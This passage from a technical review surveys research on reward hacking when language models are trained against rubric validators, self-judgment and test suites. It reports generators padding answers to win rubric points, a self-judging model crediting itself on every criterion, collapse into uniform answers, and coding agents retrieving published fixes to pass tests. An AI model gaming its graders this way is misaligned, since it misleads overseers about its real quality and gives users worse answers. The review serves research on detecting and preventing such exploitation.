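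The smaller validator had a Youden's index (J) of 0.59 on single requirements but only 0.14 on whole answers. The benefit for training was smaller, with checklists leading to a score of 84.2% and whole-answer verdicts to 80.8%. With the larger validator, whole-answer verdicts did slightly better than checklists, at 85.6%. One possible reason is that a validator reading the whole answer also detects problems with the content, which the program doesn't check for, so the program counts these detections as mistakes.

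Averaging many small verdicts cancels some random errors, but not a validator's tendency to accept too much. If the validator's mistakes on *K* equally weighted criteria are independent, the variance of the reward is at most 1/(4*K*). As with the acceptance rate for whole answers, the average reward is *f* + J × the share of criteria met, where *f* is now the false-positive rate on single criteria. For GPT-OSS-20B, *f* was about 0.28. An answer that meets all five of its criteria would earn 0.87 on average, one that meets four would earn 0.76, and one that meets none would earn 0.28. Missing one requirement therefore lowers the reward only slightly, even if that requirement matters most.

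Better checklists also raised the score. After 200 training steps with the smaller validator, it was 75.1% with checklists written by the untrained generator, 82.4% with checklists written by the stronger model DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the true list of requirements.

Dash and colleagues also used one model as both generator and validator. Without safeguards, its score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps. This fits their explanation that the model raised its own reward by answering "yes" to almost every criterion. Adding labelled examples and a penalty for unjustified "yes" verdicts brought the score to 77.0%.

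### Training against a weak and a strong validator

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how far a generator exploits a separate validator. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each subject, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the validator and another used the more accurate but more expensive GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, graded the answers with the same rubrics but was not used in training.

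Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training validator now credited but had not credited at the previous checkpoint. They then calculated what share of this new credit the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that all three panel models reject / weight of all newly credited criteria.

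If the validator newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and the whole panel rejects four of them, the exploitation rate is 40%. Criteria that split the panel don't count as exploited, which keeps the estimate low.

| Subject | Training validator | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 15% and 21% |
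| Science | GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | Stayed between 19% and 28% |

The rate can rise because false credit becomes more common or because real improvements become rarer. Real improvement, as measured by the panel, did stop under the weak validator. In medicine, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Larger generators, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, reached higher panel scores, but their exploitation rates also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

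HealthBench gave a similar result with different rubrics and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The untrained model scored 0.214. With the weak validator, the score peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. With the strong validator, it reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that. Even the weakly supervised model ended well above its starting point on this test, although exploitation wasted much of its training.

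### Three recurring mistakes

GPT-5.4 wrote one sentence for each of 53,447 cases of exploited criteria, explaining why the validator had been wrong. A smaller model sorted these explanations into three groups of similar size. The examples here are invented, except for the criterion in the last one.

- **Partial satisfaction (36.0%).** The criterion has several parts, and the validator accepts an answer that covers only some of them. For example, it asks for a drug's usual dose and its daily maximum, and the answer gives only the usual dose.
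- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The validator credits something the answer never states. The criterion asks for a warning not to drive, and the answer says only that the drug causes drowsiness.
- **Imprecise matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic but does not make the required claim. The criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume rises more than red cell mass in pregnancy, and the answer says that blood volume rises.

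The grading instructions already required the validator to reject a criterion if any required part was missing. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of the three kinds were nearly the same for both validators and changed little during training. The stronger validator therefore made fewer mistakes but still made all three kinds.

### Higher rubric scores, worse answers

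A validator that applies a rubric perfectly can still reward a bad answer if the rubric leaves something out. To separate this problem from validator error, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare answers from the untrained model with answers from the medical model trained under the strong validator. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the same three models preferred the untrained one on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

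| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It met 42.5% of the criteria for including content, up from 27.6%, but 49.6% of those for avoiding faults, down from 51.6%. The largest increase was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer.

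Judges working without a rubric were instructed to rate conciseness and count false claims, so they were bound to penalise long answers with more errors. The study did not survey patients or doctors about which answers they preferred. The gap was also smaller on HealthBench questions, where the overall rating fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench rubrics put 22.5% of their weight on avoiding faults. This fits the explanation that missing penalties cause the problem, but these comparisons are only correlations.

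### Adding up the points

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) offers another explanation, that adding up separate criteria lets easy points make up for a serious omission, as in the chest-pain example. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro graded both.

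The researchers then changed one feature of the reward at a time.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Sum, with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
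| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers or changing the weights barely helped, but grouping the criteria recovered about a third of the loss. In the chest-pain example, one group could cover what to do now (call an ambulance, don't take someone else's medicine) and another the explanation (causes and tests). The dangerous answer and the bare instruction to call an ambulance would then tie at 0.5, which is an improvement, but points from one group can still make up for failure in another. The failure clauses in the last row list faults, such as delaying urgent care, that cancel all of a group's points.

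The incentive was visible before training. Adding the name of a relevant item, without any analysis, to the untrained model's answers raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

None of the rewards restored appropriateness to the untrained model's level. Training the model to imitate example answers from the same dataset raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the medical questions were not the obstacle. The effect of training varied by subject. With summed criteria, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in creative and practical writing.

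### A warning signal from the model's own probabilities

Having three leading models grade every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalisation gap, which needs no validator:

1. The generator writes ten answers to each of 300 prompts with the rubric in view.
2. The researchers calculate how probable the generator finds each answer with the rubric in view, as an average log-probability per token.
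3. They repeat the calculation for the same answers with the rubric hidden.
4. They subtract the first average from the second.

If the averages are −0.9 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, the gap is −0.3. A gap closer to zero means that the generator has learned to write much the same way without the rubric as with it.

Within each of the four main runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training validator's score peaked at or near the end of every run, so it did not show when the panel's score began to fall. In the medical runs with the weak validator, the checkpoint where the gap peaked scored at most 0.13 points below the best checkpoint on the panel's 100-point scale. The checkpoint with the highest training validator score was 0.45 to 1.81 points below the best.

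The signal can't detect what the rubric leaves out, because it compares the generator with answers written to satisfy that rubric. With the strong validator, the gap kept improving until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Is the panel any more reliable?

The panel also consists of language models, so it may share mistakes with the validators it is meant to check. To test the panel, the researchers compared its verdicts with about 3,200 expert labels in each subject. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for met criteria and another for unmet criteria, then averages the two. A score of 100 means perfect agreement.

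| Grader | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| Panel models, individually | 79.7 to 80.9 | 79.4 to 81.3 |
| Unanimous panel | 80.5 | 80.3 |

Mahmoud and colleagues note that this is similar to the agreement between human graders. This agreement supports the panel's verdict on GPT-4o-mini, but GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel did. The panel may therefore have been wrong to reject some of the 15% to 28% of new credit that it rejected under the strong validator. The labelled answers also came from older GPT-4 models, not from a generator trained to score well with a validator. Such a generator can get undeserved credit from a reference model too. Gupta and Joshi describe one that was trained with a reasoning judge and also learned to get undeserved credit from the stronger judge used for evaluation.

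Experiments where the truth is known avoid this difficulty. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) describes training a model with 4 billion parameters on deliberately degraded validators while a program scored every answer exactly. In every repetition of one experiment, the flawed validator led to a lower true reward than exact scoring did. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed with biases planted in the validator. Gupta and Joshi report that training exploited six of eight planted biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and that an auditing agent detected all six cases. These results show that exploitation happens, but not how often it happens with ordinary validators. Mahmoud and colleagues trained only one model in each setting, so chance differences between runs could affect their exact figures.

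### More robust rubric rewards

One remedy is to have a program check every criterion it can. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. For a criterion with a definite answer, such as the time shown on a clock, a language model copies the value from the generator's answer and a program compares it with the correct one. The language model receives neither the image nor the correct value, so it can't fill in an answer that the generator never gave.

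This arrangement wrongly gave credit to 18.0% of answers written to deceive the grader. The rate was 21.2% without the program and 22.4% when the language model could see the correct value. The reward is also zero if the answer fails any criterion marked as essential. If calling an ambulance were essential, the dangerous chest-pain answer would get zero, and the answer that only says to call one would still get 0.5. Across 15 benchmarks, the trained model averaged 78.2, compared with 77.4 after training on final answers alone and 73.5 before training.

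Another approach is to repair the rubric before training. *RubricArmor* (2026) does this by using adversarial answers to search for the rubric's weaknesses. But a rubric finalized before training can miss bad behavior that appears only during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest updating the rubric as the generator changes, and mention methods that derive new criteria by comparing answers.

A simpler way to vary the reward is to hide part of the rubric at each training step. Many rubrics repeat general criteria such as "well-organized", so a generator can score points everywhere with the same headings and bullet points. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) removed a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each step, using the same selection for all answers to a prompt. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion then adds nothing to the score when that criterion is missing.

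They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the validator and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. Without dropout, the score Sonnet gave on hard medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score GPT-4o-mini gave rose to 72%. Dropping half the criteria raised Sonnet's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

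Dropout made the decline smaller but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16 points from its peak, compared with 22 points without dropout. The peaks were similar, so stopping training at the right moment would have helped more than dropout did, but a developer would need a trustworthy signal to know when to stop. Giving more weight to the criteria that best separated the answers made the medical score late in training worse than it was with no change.

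The generator can also write a rubric. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Think-with-Rubrics*, trained a model to list its own criteria before answering and rewarded it for meeting both those criteria and a supplied rubric. On three instruction-following tests, it averaged 3.87 points higher than a model trained only on the supplied rubric. A model that sets its own criteria could choose trivial ones, so the reward also favours lists of about ten. This discourages very short lists, but a model could still write ten easy criteria.

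## Repeated rounds in which verdicts become training data

A developer can train a generator on a validator's verdicts in repeated rounds, with each new version of the generator writing the answers for the next round. Some methods also retrain the validator between rounds. A mistaken verdict can affect every later round because it changes the model that writes the next answers.

### Supervision built from smaller questions

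Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed an early method of this kind, iterated amplification. They designed it for tasks too complex for a person to judge, such as choosing between two designs for a city's transit system. Nobody can judge such a design at a glance, and its results take years to appear. But a person can split the question into smaller ones about cost, usefulness and risk, and then split those again. One round goes like this:

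1. A person receives a question and writes several subquestions.
2. Copies of the model answer the subquestions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The model trains to give the combined answer directly, without help.

At first the model's answers are useless, and it learns only the simple answers that the person can give alone. It can then help the person answer slightly harder questions, learn those answers too, and so on. The method works as long as a person with several copies of the model does better than one copy. No step compares the final answer with ground truth, so what counts as a good answer depends entirely on how the person splits questions and combines answers. In the experiments the model imitated the combined answers, but Christiano and colleagues expected that many applications would instead use them to train a reward model, which would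 act as a validator.

One of their five test tasks shows how errors enter the training data. The model receives a rule that sends each of 64 items to some item in the same set, and has to say where an item ends up after as many as 63 applications. To apply the rule 32 times, it can apply it 16 times and then 16 times again. Each half is a subquestion, and if either answer is wrong, the combined answer is wrong too and becomes a training example. Suppose the model is right 99% of the time about two applications, its errors are independent, and training copies them without adding new ones. It will be right 98% of the time about four applications, 96% about eight, 92% about 16 and 85% about 32.

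In the experiments, accuracy dropped only slightly from one level to the next. The model kept training on questions at every level, so better answers to easy questions soon led to better training examples for hard ones. It learned all five tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on correct answers. But a program split the questions and combined the answers by a correct procedure, and the smallest questions always received correct answers. A person splitting a question about a transit system might forget to ask about maintenance costs, and more rounds of training would not reveal the omission.

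### A loop that corrects only the errors it detects

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, studied a loop intended to save money. A cheap generator answers every question, and a validator checks each answer. When the validator rejects an answer, a stronger, more expensive model writes a replacement. In the corrective version of the loop, the generator trains on these replacements so that it needs fewer in the next round.

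A simplified example shows what can go wrong. Suppose the generator answers 40% of questions wrongly. The validator accepts every correct answer and rejects three quarters of the wrong ones. Each round of training halves the number of errors that the validator rejects and leaves the others unchanged. The measured error is the share of the generator's answers that the validator rejects.

| Rounds completed | Measured error | Undetected error | True error | Share of errors missed |
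|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 10% | 40% | 25% |
| 1 | 15% | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 10% | 17.5% | 57% |
| 3 | 3.8% | 10% | 13.8% | 73% |
| 4 | 1.9% | 10% | 11.9% | 84% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 10% | 10.9% | 91% |

After five rounds, the measured error is about 1% and the true error about 11%. The generator has improved a great deal, but much less than the measured error suggests. The validator's false-positive rate has risen from 25% to 91%, and its Youden's index (J) has fallen from 0.75 to 0.09, although the validator never changed. This happened because training removed the errors that the validator could detect, leaving mostly errors that it misses.

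Correcting the score with the validator's original error rates barely helps. The validator now accepts 99.1% of the answers. With a true-positive rate of 1 and the original false-positive rate of 0.25, the correction formula gives an accuracy of 98.8%, but the true accuracy is 89.1%. The developer would have to measure the false-positive rate again on the new generator's answers.

More rounds would bring the true error close to 10% but no lower. Rajput and colleagues derive this floor from the generator's initial error rate *q*₀ and the validator's initial false-positive rate β₀:

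error floor = *q*₀ × β₀,

which here is 0.4 × 0.25 = 10%. Their full model also allows training to affect the undetected errors. Practice on detected errors may teach the generator something that fixes some of the others. If removing ten points of detected error also removes two points of undetected error, the floor in the example drops to 4%.

Training can also add undetected errors. In the self-training version of the loop, the generator trains on its own accepted answers as well as the replacements, and some of the accepted answers are wrong. If this increases the undetected errors by a tenth in each round, and nothing reduces them, the true error falls to 16.5% after four rounds and then rises to 17.0% after five, while the measured error falls in every round.

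The researchers tested these predictions on a small simulated classifier over eight rounds, repeated 20 times. The classifier was wrong 44% of the time at first, and the validator accepted 76% of its errors, so the formula gave a floor of 33%. The share of wrong answers that reached users levelled off at 25% in the corrective loop and 30% in the self-training loop, while the measured error stayed near 5%. The formula gave an upper limit here because training fixed many errors that the validator could not detect. The simulation is weak evidence that a floor exists, since the researchers designed the validator to accept everything in one region.

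### Measurements on language models

Rajput and colleagues measured the share of errors that real validators miss by using mathematics problems with known answers and hiding the answers from the validator. They first kept GPT-4o-mini as the validator and varied the size of the generator, using Qwen2.5 models on school mathematics. The validator missed 12% of the errors made by the smallest model (0.5 billion parameters) and 55% of those made by the 14-billion-parameter model. Its miss rates for the three largest models (7 to 32 billion parameters) were similar, within the margin of error. No training took place in this comparison. The likely explanation is again that stronger generators make subtler mistakes.

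On harder competition problems, GPT-4o-mini as the validator missed 42% of the 7-billion-parameter generator's mistakes, while the stronger GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini missed only 5% to 9%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of the answers when only 39% were wrong. These figures imply that it rejected about 15% of the correct answers, for a J of about 0.8. That is good by the standards of this field, but the stronger model would have to replace the answers to nearly half of the questions.

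The researchers then ran the corrective loop with the 7-billion-parameter generator and GPT-4o-mini. The measured error of the answers that reached users stayed near 3% in every round, while the true error ranged from 14% to 32%. Each of these answers had either passed the validator used to measure the error or come from the stronger model, so a low measured error was almost guaranteed. Much of the gap existed before any training, since the true error stayed near 13% when the generator did not train.

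The true error rose because training made the generator worse. The same happened with a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and with replacements from several different models. In some runs the generator eventually got every answer wrong, because training on the hardest examples broke its answer format. These results show that a validator can fail to detect a severe decline, but they provide little evidence about the error floor, which applies to a loop that improves the generator. Rajput and colleagues never observed the floor in a real language model. They also ran each training experiment only once, so another run might go differently.

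### Training on the model's own agreement

Some methods use no separate validator. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B write 32 answers to each problem and treated the most common final answer as correct. They gave a reward of 1 to each answer that matched it and 0 to the rest.

If the most common answer to a problem is right, this rule judges every answer correctly, so J is 1. J is negative when the most common answer is wrong. For example, if the model gives one wrong answer 12 times, the right answer 10 times and various other wrong answers 10 times, the rule rejects all 10 correct answers and accepts 12 of the 22 wrong ones, so J is −0.55. Training then reinforces the mistake, as with the wrong answer keys that Zhu and Kang tested, and here it also makes the label less likely to change in later rounds.

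At first, the method worked about as well as training on ground truth. On two of three training sets, both methods reached roughly the same peak accuracy on separate competition problems, about twice the original model's. On DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward jumped. The model had started to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to every problem, which earned the maximum reward because all 32 answers agreed.

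Three changes prevented or delayed the collapse:

- **Stopping early:** accuracy on 1% of the problems, held back with their correct answers, showed when to stop.
- **Fixed labels:** the original model's most common answers served as labels throughout, so the generator could not change them. Accuracy was similar to that of the original method before its collapse.
- **Easier problems:** the researchers trained only on the easiest third, where the most common answer is more likely to be right.

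The first remedy needs some ground truth, but far less than training on ground truth would. The second suggests that updating the labels added little in these experiments and made training less stable.

### How close self-judgment comes to ground truth

A model can also judge its answers one by one. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), a study from Google, tested this on puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The model judged each of its solutions several times, and the researchers kept only the solutions on which its verdicts mostly agreed. They then trained the model to prefer the solutions it had accepted to those it had rejected.

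Gemma 3 4B initially solved 31.0% of the test puzzles. One round of training on its own verdicts raised this to 40.7%, but later gains were smaller, and three rounds raised it to only 44.1%. Training with ground truth reached 46.6% after a single round and 53.3% with the best schedule.

When ground truth is scarce, it may matter which round a developer uses it in. Training on the model's own verdicts for easy puzzles, then on ground truth for harder ones, reached 53.3%, the same as two rounds of ground truth. Training on ground truth for the easy puzzles, then on the model's own verdicts for the harder ones, reached only 48.0%. The model's verdicts were apparently good enough to replace ground truth on the easy puzzles but not on the harder ones.

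Larger models can do better. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model criticised and revised its solutions, and was then trained to prefer the revisions it accepted over the versions it had rejected. It reached 52.8%, close to the 53.6% achieved with ground truth. The same procedure did not help the 1-billion-parameter model, which often turned correct solutions into wrong ones.

Self-judgment also helped less on open-ended questions, where the 4-billion-parameter model gained 1.6 points on one mathematics test and 2.9 on another. The researchers suspect that the model could not reliably recognise flawed reasoning in such answers, but they could not confirm this because they had no ground truth for the training questions. Training made a single attempt more likely to be right but hardly changed the chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts, so the model had mostly become more consistent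 at solving puzzles it could already sometimes solve.

### Errors that survive repeated correction

Repeated verdicts can preserve errors even without training. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked six models questions about medical images and had each model check its own answers. The models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers on average. For all six, the odds of accepting a mistake were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the mistake was the model's own rather than another model's, after adjusting for how lenient each model was and how convincing each model's mistakes were.

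Each model then received its own verdict and explanation as feedback and could revise its answer, for five turns in all. Across the five sets of questions, between 66.9% and 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong but accepted, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up correct. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% for the first answers to 38.6% for the final ones. Training on the accepted answers would have taught the models many of these mistakes.

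Hiding the proposed answer and asking the model to solve the problem again did not help much, because the model repeated the same or a compatible error in 79% of cases. Asking a narrower question about the image did help. To write that question, the model answers the problem again without seeing its first answer, then turns the difference between the two answers into a neutral question about the image. For example, if one answer places a shadow in the left lung and the other in the right, the question is which side the shadow is on. A fresh copy of the model looks at the image without seeing either answer, and the first answer is kept only if this observation supports it.

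With this procedure, the share of initially wrong answers that the validator accepted at some point in the five turns fell from 87.7% to 42.7%. The better verdicts stopped the loop from lowering accuracy, but final accuracy was 41.3%, almost the same as before any revision.

### When filtered answers improve a model

Training repeatedly on a model's unfiltered output can make the model steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out when a validator can prevent this in a simple case. A generator labels examples as one of two classes, a validator rejects some of the labels, and a new model trains on the rest. Let *t* and *f* again be the validator's true-positive and false-positive rates. With unlimited data and independent errors, the new model becomes perfect if the share of wrong labels before filtering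 is below

1 / (1 + *f* / *t*).

Above this threshold, the model learns the exact opposite of the truth. Staying below it is equivalent to having more than half of the accepted labels correct. The hypothetical validator from earlier, with a *t* of 0.8 and an *f* of 0.3, therefore works when up to 73% of the labels are wrong before filtering. It would produce a perfect model if half of those labels were correct, and a perfectly wrong one if only 20% were.

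Such a sharp boundary is unlikely for open-ended answers, because programs or essays can be wrong in different ways, whereas with two classes all wrong labels for an example are the same. In the programming experiment by Zhou and colleagues, training helped even when only a quarter of the examples were correct. Feng and colleagues also found that a stronger model is not always the better validator. Training on news summaries written by Llama-2 gave better results when Llama-2 itself selected them than when the stronger Llama-3 did.

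Repeated rounds can have a different outcome from a single one. Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied a generator that estimates an unknown quantity and a validator that has its own, possibly wrong, belief about it. The validator accepts generated data that is reasonably consistent with its belief. Filtering makes the generator's estimate less variable, but also pulls it towards the validator's belief. If enough accepted data is available in each round, the distance between the two shrinks roughly as

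distance after *k* rounds = ρ^*k* × initial distance,

where ρ is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose the true value is 10, the generator's first estimate is 6 and the validator's belief is 11. If ρ is 0.5, the estimates in the following rounds are 8.5, 9.75, 10.38 and 10.69, and they keep approaching 11. The error falls from 4 to 0.25 in two rounds and then grows back towards 1.

The generator's final error equals the validator's error, so repeated training reduces the generator's error in the long run only if the validator starts closer to the truth than the generator does. A generator that started at 9.5 would improve for one round but eventually end up twice as far from the truth as it began. Making the validator stricter changes how quickly the generator approaches the validator's belief, but not where it ends up.

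Yi and colleagues trained a model on 500 images of handwritten digits, then retrained it 40 times on its own best images, as chosen by a validator. On a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, it reached 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a model trained on all 60,000 real images. The validator had itself been trained on those 60,000 images, so its choices contained information that the model lacked. With weaker validators, the model stopped improving early or got worse. The theory also assumes that a single true value exists, which is doubtful for tasks such as writing.

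Even a perfect validator does not guarantee progress. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) analyses a validator that accepts any answer within δ of the truth. The generator adds random variation of size σ to its answers. If training updates all of the generator's parameters, the part of its squared error inherited from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to (δ/σ)⁴ when δ is small compared with σ. Halving δ then makes this part about 16 times smaller and roughly halves the number of accepted answers. The accepted answers are more accurate, so the new estimate does not become noisier as long as enough of them remain.

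The generator's answers need some random variation. If it always gives its usual answer, it passes mainly on questions it already answers well, so training on the accepted answers improves it little. Too much variation makes the accepted data noisy again. If the developer updates only some of the parameters, making the validator stricter can first reduce the error and then increase it, because errors in the other parameters add noise and fewer accepted answers are left to average it out. If the developer updates all the parameters, the inherited error shrinks by a constant factor each round when δ is small enough compared with σ, but it can't shrink quickly when δ is large.

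### Updating the check as the generator changes

If training leaves the errors that a validator can't detect, a natural remedy is to keep improving the validator. *The Verification Horizon*, from the Qwen team, argues that no fixed reward stays effective as a generator improves, so the reward has to improve with it. The main evidence comes from training programming agents on repair tasks scored by tests.

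The agents could pass the tests without doing the repair themselves, for example by finding the published fix online. The team had removed later changes from each project's history and cut off internet access for tasks that did not need it. Agents still retrieved a published solution in 4.3% of attempts, and 72% of these passed, compared with 60% of all attempts.

The team therefore added a monitor that checks an agent's commands, network requests and file changes against a list of suspicious patterns and lowers the reward if any match. After each period of training, another AI agent reviews recent attempts, especially those that passed the tests or triggered the monitor. If it finds a new shortcut that keeps recurring, the team adds it to the list before training continues.

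After ordinary training, 28.57% of attempts across three versions of SWE-bench passed the tests but triggered the monitor, and 40.22% passed without triggering it. After training with the monitor, the figures were 0.56% and 60.53%. The total pass rate was therefore lower with the monitor, at 61% instead of 69%, so a developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the agent that cheated more.

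The monitor that shaped the training also determined which successes counted as clean in these figures, so a shortcut missing from its list would count as a real repair. The team compared the monitor only with no monitor, not with one whose list stayed fixed, so the results don't show how much the updates contributed. The updates changed a list of patterns used alongside the tests, so the results also don't show whether retraining a language-model validator would work as well.

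Retraining such a validator requires information about the errors it misses. DeepSeekMath-V2's automatic labelling used repeated critiques from the validator, which can't supply this information when every critique misses the same flaw. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, obtained it from reference solutions. A model that can't find the flaw in an answer can often find it by comparing the answer with a correct solution. The researchers gave one copy of the model the reference solution and trained another copy to produce the same feedback without it. The second copy can then judge answers to problems that have no reference solution.

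Qwen3-8B served as both generator and validator in the test, and the generator could revise its answer for up to 20 rounds. With an untrained validator, the validator's scores rose from round to round while accuracy stayed about the same. With the trained validator, accuracy on the hardest science questions reached 21.0%, compared with 2.1% with the untrained one and 1.5% without revision. When both validators accepted the same share of answers, the trained one's precision was three to five times as high.

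The researchers then used the trained validator's feedback to train a generator that had stopped improving with ordinary reinforcement learning. Its success rate on hard mathematics problems rose from 36.7% to 47.7%, even when it answered without the validator's help. However, most of the improvement was possible without a trained validator. On the hard and hardest problems combined, the generator's unaided success rate rose from 23.7% to 29.8% with its own untrained feedback, and to 31.2% with the trained validator's feedback. The trained validator made more difference when the generator could also revise its answers at test time.

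Throughout this training, the reward came from correct final answers and the validator only gave advice, so a misleading comment could waste an attempt but could not lead to a reward for a wrong answer. Problems without known answers lack this safeguard, and the experiments don't show whether a validator trained on mathematics or science problems with reference solutions would remain reliable on unsolved ones.

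### Independent audits

A developer can also have people or a trusted checker examine a sample of the answers that the validator accepts. Rajput and colleagues recommend doing this regularly, because any figure calculated from the validator's verdicts shares its errors. In the corrective loop example, about 10% of the accepted answers are wrong after five rounds, so a random sample of 30 would contain at least one error about 96% of the time. A sample of 100 would estimate the share of errors to within about six percentage points, if the auditors judge correctly.

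Removing the errors takes much more work than finding them. In the simulation by Rajput and colleagues, auditing 40% of the answers and training on the corrections lowered the final error only from 25% to 22%, because the validator could already judge many of the audited answers. Rejecting any answer that at least one of four validators rejected lowered the final error to 14%, but required four verdicts per answer. The simulated validators also had independent blind spots, whereas real language models often make the same mistakes. The researchers suggest auditing the answers about which the validator is least certain, but this would miss errors that it confidently accepts.
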